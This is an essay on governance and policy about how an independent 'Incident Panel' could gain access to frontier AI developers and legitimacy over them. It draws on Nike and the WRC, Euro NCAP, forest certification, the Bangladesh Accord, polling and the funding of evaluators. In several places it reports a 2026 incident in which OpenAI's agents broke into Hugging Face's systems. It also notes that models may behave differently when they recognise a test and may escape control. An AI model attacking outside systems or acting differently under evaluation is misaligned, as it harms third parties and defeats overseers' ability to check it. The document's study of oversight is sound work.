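Universities' bargaining power probably did most to change Nike's position on access. Universities had already funded and endorsed the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) for about fifteen years when Nike shut it out of the Hansae factory. Bad publicity clearly mattered too, and protesters picketed Nike in more than 20 cities in July 2017. But Nike had responded to the Hansae findings in 2016 by working on repairs there while still refusing general access. It gave way on access only after universities had let licences lapse or threatened to. The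 WRC's *Update Concerning Nike and Factory Access* (2017) says that the protocol's value ultimately comes from the labour requirements in universities' licensing contracts.

Nike was also more isolated than in 2000. According to Nova and Hensler, it was by then the only university licensee that refused to give the WRC access, so universities could ask it to accept what its competitors already accepted.

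Inspectors' access did not oblige Nike to accept their findings. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Thailand* (2023) complains that Nike rejected its evidence that Hong Seng Knitting, a Thai supplier, had coerced workers into giving up wages they were owed. Nike relied on an audit it had commissioned from another firm and would not show the WRC. Universities were still discussing the case with Nike, and the factory was still refusing to provide the back pay.

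### Who pays for oversight of AI developers

The main independent bodies in AI have raised a lot of money, but few of their sponsors could pressure a developer the way Georgetown pressured Nike.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits and develop standards for them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, says that no donor provides most of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google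 DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models.

One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, is a specialist insurer, so unlike a foundation it can press companies to accept audits by refusing to cover those that won't. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer gave money because it saw the value of audits in checking compliance with standards it was writing. The insurer therefore has a commercial interest in which standards auditors use. It also has little power over the largest developers so far, since they can do without one specialist's policies.

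METR is funded by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British AI Security Institute. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier said that it was open to gifts from laboratory employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also explained that METR needs so much money because it has to compete with the laboratories for researchers.

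METR still uses large amounts of free computing on developers' models. It also earns a small part of its income by giving technical advice to the European AI Office, which has some power over developers because it enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI. However, the Office does not make developers admit METR's staff.

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute its largest gift, in cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million. The gift pays for reports and campaigns, but Buterin does not control anything that frontier developers need. The Midas Project, a much smaller nonprofit that publicises AI companies' broken promises, also has no known sponsor with power over those companies. Both groups can embarrass a developer but cannot make it open its records.

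The lesson from Nike for the Incident Panel is to look for a sponsor that already has a contract with developers. A hospital chain that bought a developer's models could require in the contract that the developer let the Panel investigate, as Georgetown did for the WRC. It would help if many customers did this at once, because a developer could punish a single customer by offering better terms to that customer's competitors.

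### Whose interests a sponsored overseer serves

Developers and other critics object that an overseer with wealthy sponsors will serve the sponsors. The writer Kevin Bass made this charge against METR in September 2026, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports his claim without verifying it. Bass argued that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive, and that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR through his foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving. Forbes has estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic, which could have been worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation.

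Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. This answers a charge of personal greed, but the foundation could still have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though METR says it has many others.

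Some of the supporters METR acknowledges have clearer ties to Anthropic. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round.

These ties give donors a possible motive to influence METR, but they do not show that any donor did so. METR publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report failed to support its own conclusion, a finding that a donor hoping for a higher share price would be unlikely to want. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident admitted that worry about future invitations, not about donors, influenced their drafting. On this evidence, dependence on developers for access is the better-documented problem, although people may be slower to notice or admit a donor's influence.

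Others suspect that commercial rivals are backing the watchdogs. In 2025, while fighting Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including The Midas Project, and asked about their funding. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. But neither group seems to have favoured xAI. The Institute's latest index gave xAI an F and OpenAI a C, and The Midas Project publicly criticised xAI in 2025 for missing its own deadline to publish a safety policy.

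A subtler version of the charge is that donors can influence oversight without giving any instructions. Orchestrators choose intermediaries that already agree with them, and philanthropists can do the same. Even if every researcher they fund is honest, the donors will still have influenced which groups exist and which risks those groups study. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, belong to one network that grew with effective altruist funding. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage while affiliated with the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that donates to AVERI.

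The funding is concentrated as well. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers carried out 68 percent of them internally. The outside evaluators' funding came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain. If twelve organisations with the same few funders agree about a risk, outsiders should not count that as twelve independent opinions.

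Disclosure helps outsiders make that adjustment. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more to the research group, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Readers can see how much Epoch AI relies on one source, but publishing the figure does not reduce that reliance.

Having many funders reduces their influence over an overseer only if their interests differ. The WRC's universities came closer to this than the funders of most AI groups do, since they had different donors, sports contracts and local politics. No donor provides most of AVERI's money, but several donors could still share a view of AI or depend on the same companies' success. Such shared interests may become harder to avoid. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their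 wealth to charity, and raises the concern that donations from a company's staff could become the main funding for those meant to oversee it. METR's rule excludes gifts made by such staff or at their direction, but as worded it might not exclude money they give to a foundation that then independently chooses to fund METR.

A pooled levy removes the donor's choice of whom to fund, if someone can make the contributors pay. Universities pay the WRC because they have codes to enforce and students who notice when they don't enforce them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a 20 percent cap on contributions, which is far looser than the WRC's. Evaluators could instead charge developers for their work, as Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) recommends, but they would then have to keep those developers satisfied.

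An overseer can also put some distance between its funder and its findings. A single large gift, like Buterin's, gives the donor less influence over an overseer than grants that come up for renewal every year. The Future of Life Institute's use of outside graders also helps, although its own staff gather the evidence. Such arrangements may not satisfy a hostile audience. Max Mosley, a long-standing critic of the tabloids, had his family's money passed to IMPRESS, a British press regulator, through a separate trust, but newspapers still treated the money as his.

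## How public recognition is won and what it can do

A sponsor's money could keep the Incident Panel open, but it would not convince the public that developers owe the Panel an answer. Campaigners for outside oversight often cite opinion polls as proof that the public already believes this, but most of those polls measure worry about AI or support for regulating it. Someone can fear AI and want strict laws about it without having heard of the Panel.

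### Worry, regulation and recognition

Americans were worried about AI before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In February, 63 percent of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In September, 64 percent said in an AP-NORC poll that it was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure and hardly any of AP-NORC's were.

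Quinnipiac University's polls provide a better before-and-after measure. In March, 55 percent of the 1,397 adults surveyed expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). In late September, 53 percent did, a change well within the margin of error.

Support for regulation is also high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), so the answers came just before the White House accord.

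People who want regulation do not all want the same thing, and poll results depend partly on the options offered. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that month, 48 percent favoured a pause in AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option, 47 percent chose it and 30 percent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

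The midterm exit polls are even weaker evidence. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the same total, 56 percent, but describes it as covering both AI and data centres.

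*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres. It draws on its researchers' own August survey, which asked 1,000 adults to explain their views. Environmental harm came up most, at 28 percent, and only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its makers. Votes against local data centres are therefore little evidence of who voters think should inspect OpenAI.

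### Whom people trust to oversee AI

Independent experts tend to come first when pollsters offer them as an option. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI for *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Independent experts got 48 percent, a new federal agency 33 percent, and an international organisation 21 percent, while 17 percent trusted nobody on the list.

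Fathom, a nonprofit, found even more trust in experts. In its *New Poll* (2026), 71 percent trusted experts to lead the "AI transition", compared with 51 percent for federal agencies and 37 percent for elected officials. But the figures for technology companies were surprisingly high, both in this poll and in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The four polls asked different questions.

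| Poll | What it asked | Result for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How much people trust the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some |
| Navigator Research, October | Which three bodies people most trust to regulate AI | 21% picked AI companies |
| Fox News, May | How much responsibility the tech industry should have | 54% a great deal |
| Fathom, April | Whom people trust to lead the AI transition | 61% trust tech companies |

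Someone who distrusts AI companies may still want them to bear responsibility, so the Fox result does not contradict Quinnipiac's. The gap between Fathom's and Navigator's results is harder to explain, though Fathom's respondents did not have to choose between companies and experts.

Government does badly in most of these surveys. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI. That might help an independent overseer, but people who distrust government do not necessarily trust other institutions. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for the research organisation RAND. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the monitoring of the most capable systems at six or higher. When asked whom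 they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people picked "none of the above" than any other answer.

Sargent and colleagues interpret that answer as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant to reject every option. Those who chose an option tended to prefer multinational or public-private partnerships. Running a powerful system is also different from overseeing the people who run it, and the list did not include independent experts.

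None of these results concerns METR, Apollo Research or any other overseer by name. The closest is from Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license or approve to assess AI developers. Its poll found 67 percent of respondents favourable to IVOs, though few can have known much about them before the pollster described them. The answers suggest that people find the idea reasonable, but they are weaker evidence that people would side with an IVO against a company whose products they use every day.

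People who agree on the description "independent expert" can also disagree about who fits it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics pointed out that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

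A pollster could measure the Panel's recognition by telling respondents that an outside group had found a fault, that the developer denied it, and that no law required the developer to reply, then asking whether it should. Half the sample would read that the group was the Panel, and the other half would read no name. If the Panel's name made no difference to how many people thought the developer should reply, the public would be supporting scrutiny in general and not the Panel.

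### What makes people accept an authority

Much of the research on how authorities win public recognition began with the police and courts. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to see those authorities as legitimate, and people who did were more likely to report obeying the law. This held even for people who had not got what they wanted. But Tyler compared people's own accounts of their experience and behaviour, so he could not fully separate cause from effect.

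Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues tested the idea in Australia by randomly assigning 60 roadside breath-testing operations either to run as usual or to use a script in which officers explained the test, invited comments and thanked the driver. Drivers who heard the script were 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied and reported 0.07 standard deviations more compliance. These effects are small, and only about 13 percent of drivers returned the questionnaire. In a similar experiment in Scotland, drivers in the treatment group were less satisfied than those in the control group.

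*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) reports many experiments that varied both how an authority made a decision and what it decided. Fair procedures made people slightly more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome mattered far more.

International organisations are a closer comparison for the Panel, because most people never deal with them directly. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) described these organisations in different ways to people in four countries, and found that both good procedures and good results made people more confident in the organisations.

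In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Dellmuth and Tallberg showed almost 10,000 people in Britain, Germany and the United States messages that praised or criticised an international organisation. The messages came from national governments, civil society groups or the organisation itself. Those from governments and civil society groups changed people's opinions more than the organisation's own did, and criticism had more effect than praise. It made little difference whether the message concerned the organisation's procedures or its performance. The shifts were small, a fraction of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, but each person had read only one short message.

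Most people will never read the Panel's methods or appear before it, so a fair procedure will mainly impress them if someone they trust vouches for it. The Panel would therefore gain more from a consumer group's praise than from its own press releases, and one hostile president could undo much of that gain. The Panel should still give developers a fair hearing, since critics could easily attack it for being unfair.

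Most Americans' opinions on AI do not yet follow party lines. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, found the lack of polarisation striking and thought the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. This gives a new overseer a chance to find supporters in both parties, but opinions of it could change quickly if one party backed it and the other attacked it.

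### How Euro NCAP won over the car makers

On 4 February 1997 a new programme called Euro NCAP published crash-test results for seven small cars, including the Ford Fiesta, the Volkswagen Polo and the Rover 100. Britain's transport department had started the programme, and Sweden's road authority and the international motoring federation, the FIA, were early members. Testers could get the cars from dealers, so they did not need the carmakers' approval.

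In its main test, Euro NCAP drove each car at 64 kilometres an hour so that only part of its front hit a crushable barrier, with dummies inside to record the forces on a driver and passenger. European law did not yet require a comparable test, and the one it was about to introduce used a speed of 56 kilometres an hour. Euro NCAP gave each car up to four stars based on the results. The Fiesta and Polo got three, and the Rover got one. Rover stopped making the car by the end of the year, though the design was old and already selling poorly.

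Manufacturers jointly attacked Euro NCAP, complaining that its tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars. In July the Volvo S40 earned four. Volvo now had a reason to advertise its rating, which gave its rivals a reason to want stars too. In 2001, after Euro NCAP extended its scale, the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five. Manufacturers began setting star targets while designing cars, and many now pay for tests of their own models.

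Euro NCAP spread partly because motoring clubs and consumer magazines already reached millions of buyers, who could understand a star rating without reading a technical report. Buyers also wanted the information because they cared about their own and their families' safety. Swedish accident records supported the ratings. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found that in collisions with other cars, cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

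In 2017 Euro NCAP estimated that it had helped save 78,000 lives. No one can cleanly separate its contribution from the effects of new laws, better roads and ordinary engineering progress. Manufacturers can also improve a test score without improving safety as much as the score suggests. In 2016 an American institute funded by insurers tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned top marks on the driver's side, and only one did as well on the passenger side.

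A star rating for catastrophic AI risk would lack several of these advantages. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not chosen the model, and most of the agents ran on a prototype that nobody could buy. A customer has little selfish reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to harm strangers. Some customers might prefer a low-rated model because it refuses fewer requests.

Risk is also harder to measure for AI models than for cars. Researchers knew roughly how much force a human chest can stand, and road accidents are common enough to check crash-test star ratings against real injuries. No one has a comparable scale for the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, and everyone hopes there will never be enough escapes to check one. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, a problem that crash tests do not have.

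Ordinary harms to users suit a rating much better. Outsiders can test how a chatbot responds to a child who talks about self-harm, and parents would have the same selfish interest in the answer as car buyers. Child safety was the top concern in the Fathom poll, where 90 percent called it very important. The Incident Panel could start with a rating like this to build a public following, though the rating would cover only released models.

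### The critics' board that Facebook could ignore

The Real Facebook Oversight Board had far more famous members than Euro NCAP. The British journalist Carole Cadwalladr and a campaign group called The Citizens launched it in September 2020, weeks before a US presidential election and before Facebook's official Oversight Board had heard a case. Its members included the journalist Maria Ressa, the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, the heads of several American civil rights groups, and Yael Eisenstat, who had worked on election advertising at Facebook.

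The critics' board demanded that Facebook remove posts inciting violence, including the president's, and refuse advertisements about the election result until there was a clear winner. It held public meetings online and got a lot of press coverage. Facebook dismissed it as familiar critics with a new outlet. Within days the company announced limits on advertisements that claimed victory early, but many others had asked for the same thing, so the board may have made no difference.

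The critics' board never gained any power over Facebook. The company had promised to obey the official board's rulings on individual posts but had promised the critics nothing. The critics also didn't offer the public a finding to act on. A family could use Euro NCAP's stars to choose a car, but someone who agreed with the critics' statements could do little except leave Facebook, where their friends were. Cohen and Suzor argue that affected people need to organise before they can contest a company's decisions, and that there are few established ways to contest them. The critics had organised but had no established way to contest Facebook's decisions.

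Public recognition helps an overseer mainly when it affects a choice the company cares about, such as what customers buy or how legislators vote. The Panel's reports would therefore be more useful if each identified someone who could act on it, perhaps a hospital choosing a model or a senator drafting a bill.

### Whether disasters create openings

A disaster can turn a long-standing worry into a political priority. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected American politics. He found that the effect depended heavily on whether organised groups were ready to use the event to push for change.

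The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska helped outsiders gain a lasting role. In February 1990 Alyeska, the consortium that runs the Alaskan pipeline and its tanker terminal, signed a contract to fund a citizens' council and give it access to the terminal. The council's members represent local towns, fishing groups, Alaska Natives and others whom a spill would hurt. Later that year Congress passed oil-spill legislation it had argued over for more than a decade. The law required councils of this kind, so the oil companies could not end the arrangement when public anger faded.

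The 2026 incidents seem to have made AI a higher priority for Americans without making them much more afraid of it. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7 percent included AI. The share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, then to 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October.

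Most of that rise came after August, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and politicians began arguing about both. This fits Dellmuth and Tallberg's finding that people respond to prominent voices, and the public may have needed insiders to explain why the attack mattered. But the election campaign was also under way and voters were hearing a lot about data centres, so the poll cannot separate these causes.

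Some of the political push for oversight also began before the attack. In May the White House was already considering government review of new models before release (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits of frontier developers, dates from June. The attack and the resignations probably added urgency to proposals that already existed.

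Public worry alone had accomplished little before then. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72 percent of 1,001 voters wanted AI development to slow down and 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate it. More than three years later there is still no such agency, only pending bills to create one. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress about which ideas could become law, although Democrats will control it from January and some Republicans also want safeguards. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and several states had passed laws.

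So far the opening has benefited auditing as a practice more than any particular outsider. Curi describes companies and officials looking in mid-September for evaluators they could all accept. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. The White House accord came eleven days after her article and let each company choose its own auditor. An overseer that most officials had never heard of had little chance of winning recognition in that time. The Panel would need its methods, some published findings and a few respected supporters in place before the next incident.

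## How buyers, insurers and investors can make an outsider's verdict count

Universities got the Worker Rights Consortium access to Nike's suppliers by making it a condition of their licences, and a bank or hospital that buys AI models could make access for the Incident Panel a condition of purchase. The Panel would have no power of its own over developers, but developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate. Other gatekeepers can try this too, if they need a developer less than it needs them.

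### How buyers came to insist on certified wood

The political scientist Benjamin Cashore calls this "non-state market-driven" governance. Cashore's *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002) asked when private bodies that bypass the state can gain authority by working through companies' supply chains. Levin, Cashore and Koppell, in *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development*, list five features of such schemes:

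- no government uses its own authority to make companies obey the rules;
- the scheme has settled procedures that let many kinds of people take part and revise the rules;
- the rules deal with social or environmental problems;
- companies along the supply chain weigh the costs and benefits of joining;
- someone verifies that members comply.

Levin and colleagues also describe how support for a scheme tends to grow. Companies that campaigners have shamed, or that already meet most of the standard, join early. The rest would find compliance more expensive, so they stay out until the scheme relaxes its rules. If it doesn't, the industry may set up a rival. The two standards may later converge, or governments may step in and regulate. A scheme has full political legitimacy only when both businesses and campaigners treat it as the proper place to settle their disputes.

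Cashore's main case was the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded it in 1993, a year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a forest treaty. Certifiers check whether forests meet the FSC's rules, and a tracking system follows the wood to the shop.

Campaigners then targeted retailers. In October 1998, activists from the Rainforest Action Network and other groups protested at 75 Home Depot stores to stop the American home improvement chain from selling wood from old-growth forests. Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood* describes protesters chaining themselves to shelves and using a store's intercom to announce which aisle held the wood. A shareholder resolution filed in 1999 to phase out old-growth wood won only 11 percent of the vote, according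 to Trillium Asset Management, a co-filer.

Three months later, Home Depot promised to stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood. The company sold close to 10 percent of the world's lumber, according to BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999). Home Depot did not name the FSC in its statement, but it mentioned social criteria and tracking, which only the FSC then offered. Lowe's, its largest competitor, named the FSC as its preferred scheme a year later.

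Home Depot also needed someone else to do the checking because, as Jarvis, who managed its environmental purchasing, explained, it could hardly inspect forests around the world itself. It relied on FSC certification instead. A hospital that buys AI models is in much the same position, so the Panel can offer checking as well as moral pressure.

The American timber industry's trade association responded to the FSC by creating the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the mid-1990s. Its standards resembled the FSC's in places but suited industrial logging better, and it gave companies an easier way to call their wood certified. Competition led the FSC to make some of its principles easier for industry to accept, but it did not simply lower standards, since both rulebooks became more prescriptive over time, the FSC's more so.

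The effect on forests is much less certain. Daniela Miteva and colleagues found that FSC certification reduced deforestation by about 5 percentage points in logging concessions in Indonesian Borneo between 2000 and 2008. Allen Blackman and colleagues found no detectable effect in Mexico. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) still considered it unclear whether the different standards were affecting environmental outcomes. Tropical deforestation as a whole continued, partly because people clear forests for farmland, which shops don't prevent by refusing uncertified timber.

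Home Depot's interest also faded, according to the environmental group NRDC, which complains in *Home Depot* that the company took a hands-off approach to its forest policy for the next 23 years. The campaigners had won a promise but had no contract that let them enforce or update it.

### The contract that followed Rana Plaza

Clothing unions did get such a contract. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, international brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It bound the brands for five years to have independent engineers inspect their suppliers' factories, to help make repairs affordable, and to stop buying from factories that refused to cooperate. A factory owner who had never agreed to the Accord therefore had to let its engineers in or lose the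 brands' orders.

The unions could also take a brand to binding arbitration if it failed to do its part. They brought two cases in 2016 and settled both, with one brand agreeing to pay $2.3 million. The Accord thus put pressure on the gatekeepers as well as the factories, whereas nobody had been able to put such pressure on Home Depot.

The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights network, counts 222 companies among the Accord's original signatories. It says the Accord found more than 100,000 hazards and that factories had fixed 89 percent of them. But a factory can fix most of its hazards and still have locked exits, and NYU Stern (2017) found that after four years only 79 factories, including those in a rival programme, had passed their final inspections.

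The RMG Sustainability Council, which took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh in June 2020, now covers 1,773 factories. By 30 June 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards and verified repairs to 81 percent of them, according to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Follow-up inspections keep adding hazards, and the method of calculation changed in January 2026, so the drop from the earlier rate of 89 percent does not show that factories became less safe.

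Factories outside the brands' programmes did worse. Just Style reports that a government-run scheme inspected 1,549 of them, that 630 of these had closed by July 2021, and that the active ones had completed 48 percent of their repairs. Many of these factories were probably poorer to begin with, so the brands' pressure may account for only part of the difference.

Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies did not want to sign a contract that unions could enforce, so they set up the rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also inspected factories and pressed them to make repairs. The Alliance itself reported that 93 percent of repairs were complete, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. Although the Alliance demanded less of the brands, these figures do not suggest that it was more lenient with the factories.

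The Bangladeshi government was a more serious opponent. Ministers argued that the country's own inspectors could now do the job, while factory owners resented paying for repairs that foreign buyers demanded. A court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office in 2018. Sheng Lu Fashion's *Rana Plaza six years on* (2019) records repeated delays while judges considered the Accord's future, and the transfer of 100 factories to the state inspectorate in January 2019. In May 2019 the Supreme Court let the Accord stay temporarily, on terms that led to the new council.

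Factory owners sit on the council's board alongside brands and unions. The council cannot legally force brands to abandon a factory that fails to make progress, a power The Daily Star says the Accord had. In The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster*, Transparency International Bangladesh complains that state inspectors halved their inspections in a year and that corruption made the quality questionable. Foreign buyers could make factories admit inspectors, but they could not protect those inspectors' office from Bangladesh's government.

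### When a developer would give in

A simple condition, offered here only as an illustration, shows when pressure of this kind should work. A developer submits to an overseer when the business it would otherwise lose, added up over all the gatekeepers that insist on the overseer's approval, is worth more than the cost of submitting:

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ > C

Each L is the yearly profit the developer would lose from one gatekeeper, and C is the yearly cost of submitting, including staff time, delays, repairs and any leaked secrets.

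Suppose a government department is worth $120 million a year to a developer, a group of banks $150 million, and an insurer $80 million. Submitting to the Panel would cost the developer $300 million. If all three insist on the Panel's approval, refusing would cost $350 million, so the developer submits. If the department stops insisting, refusing would cost only $230 million, so the developer refuses. Each gatekeeper's demand is more effective when others make the same one, much as in Granovetter's threshold model.

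Now suppose a friendlier evaluator offers its own label for $60 million. The developer can choose that label and lose only the gatekeepers that reject it.

| Situation | Cost of refusing both | Cost of the rival label | Cost of the Panel | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three insist on the Panel | $350m | $410m | $300m | Panel |
| Banks and insurer accept the rival | $350m | $180m | $300m | Rival |
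| Only the insurer accepts the rival | $350m | $330m | $300m | Panel |
| Banks and insurer accept the rival; Panel cuts its cost | $350m | $180m | $150m | Panel |

When a developer can choose a rival evaluator, it will choose the Panel only if the gatekeepers that reject the rival are worth more to it than the $240 million it would save by switching. The Panel could reduce that saving by requiring less of developers, which is the dilemma that Cashore's theory predicts. Sharing paperwork with other evaluators might cut costs harmlessly, but skipping the inspections that developers dislike most would be dangerous.

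The condition leaves out some practical problems. A developer with more demand than computing power can replace a departing bank with a waiting customer and lose almost nothing. It may also doubt that the bank will leave. C is higher for a developer with more to hide, so commercial pressure will probably work on the more careful companies first.

### Customers and governments

Large customers currently have little bargaining power over frontier developers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Big companies report accepting terms they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because only a handful of developers sell frontier models and they all offer similar terms. Once one developer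 accepted the Panel, customers would have more power over the others, because they could threaten to switch to the one that had accepted. Other carmakers faced the same risk of losing customers after Volvo earned its four stars.

An organisation with nothing to withhold from a developer is in an even weaker position. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

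Governments buy on a much larger scale. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures use their control of budgets to stop public bodies from buying from any developer that has not answered the paper's three questions. A government could also make the outside audits in the White House accord a condition of its contracts. But officials also rely on frontier models for defence and administration, and they may want the developer's help more than an inspection.

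A dispute in early 2026 showed that even a very large buyer can fail to change a developer's terms. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, but Anthropic kept its restrictions, and OpenAI soon made an agreement with the department instead. The department was trying to remove restrictions, so an overseer cannot assume that a powerful buyer will push for safety.

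### Cloud providers and investors

A supplier of computing power could do more damage to a developer than any customer could, because the developer needs that power to train and run its models. But the big cloud providers have strong reasons not to threaten to cut a developer off. Citing an estimate by The Information, Rosenbacke and colleagues put Anthropic's computing deals at up to $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026, much of it in commitments that stretch years ahead. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose one of its biggest customers. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, so they would hurt their own investments.

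Investors have more opportunities to make an outsider's verdict count. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, and a company that sells shares to the public in the United States must tell buyers about the important risks. The banks that run the sale can be liable if those statements mislead investors, so they have reason to question the company closely and might ask for an outsider's report on how it controls its models. But they also earn their fees by completing the sale, which gives them a reason not to press too hard.

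Once the shares are on sale, a pension fund that dislikes the answer can decline to buy, but other investors may buy the shares instead. The largest funds can't easily avoid AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that these funds own shares in nearly every large company, including those now using AI models to make decisions about credit, hiring and medical diagnosis. Widespread failures would hurt the funds, and no single AI company would cover the losses, so the funds have a reason to want oversight of the whole industry. So far, though, investors have mostly rewarded speed. Nearly nine in ten votes also went against the campaigners at Home Depot in 1999, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on shareholders.

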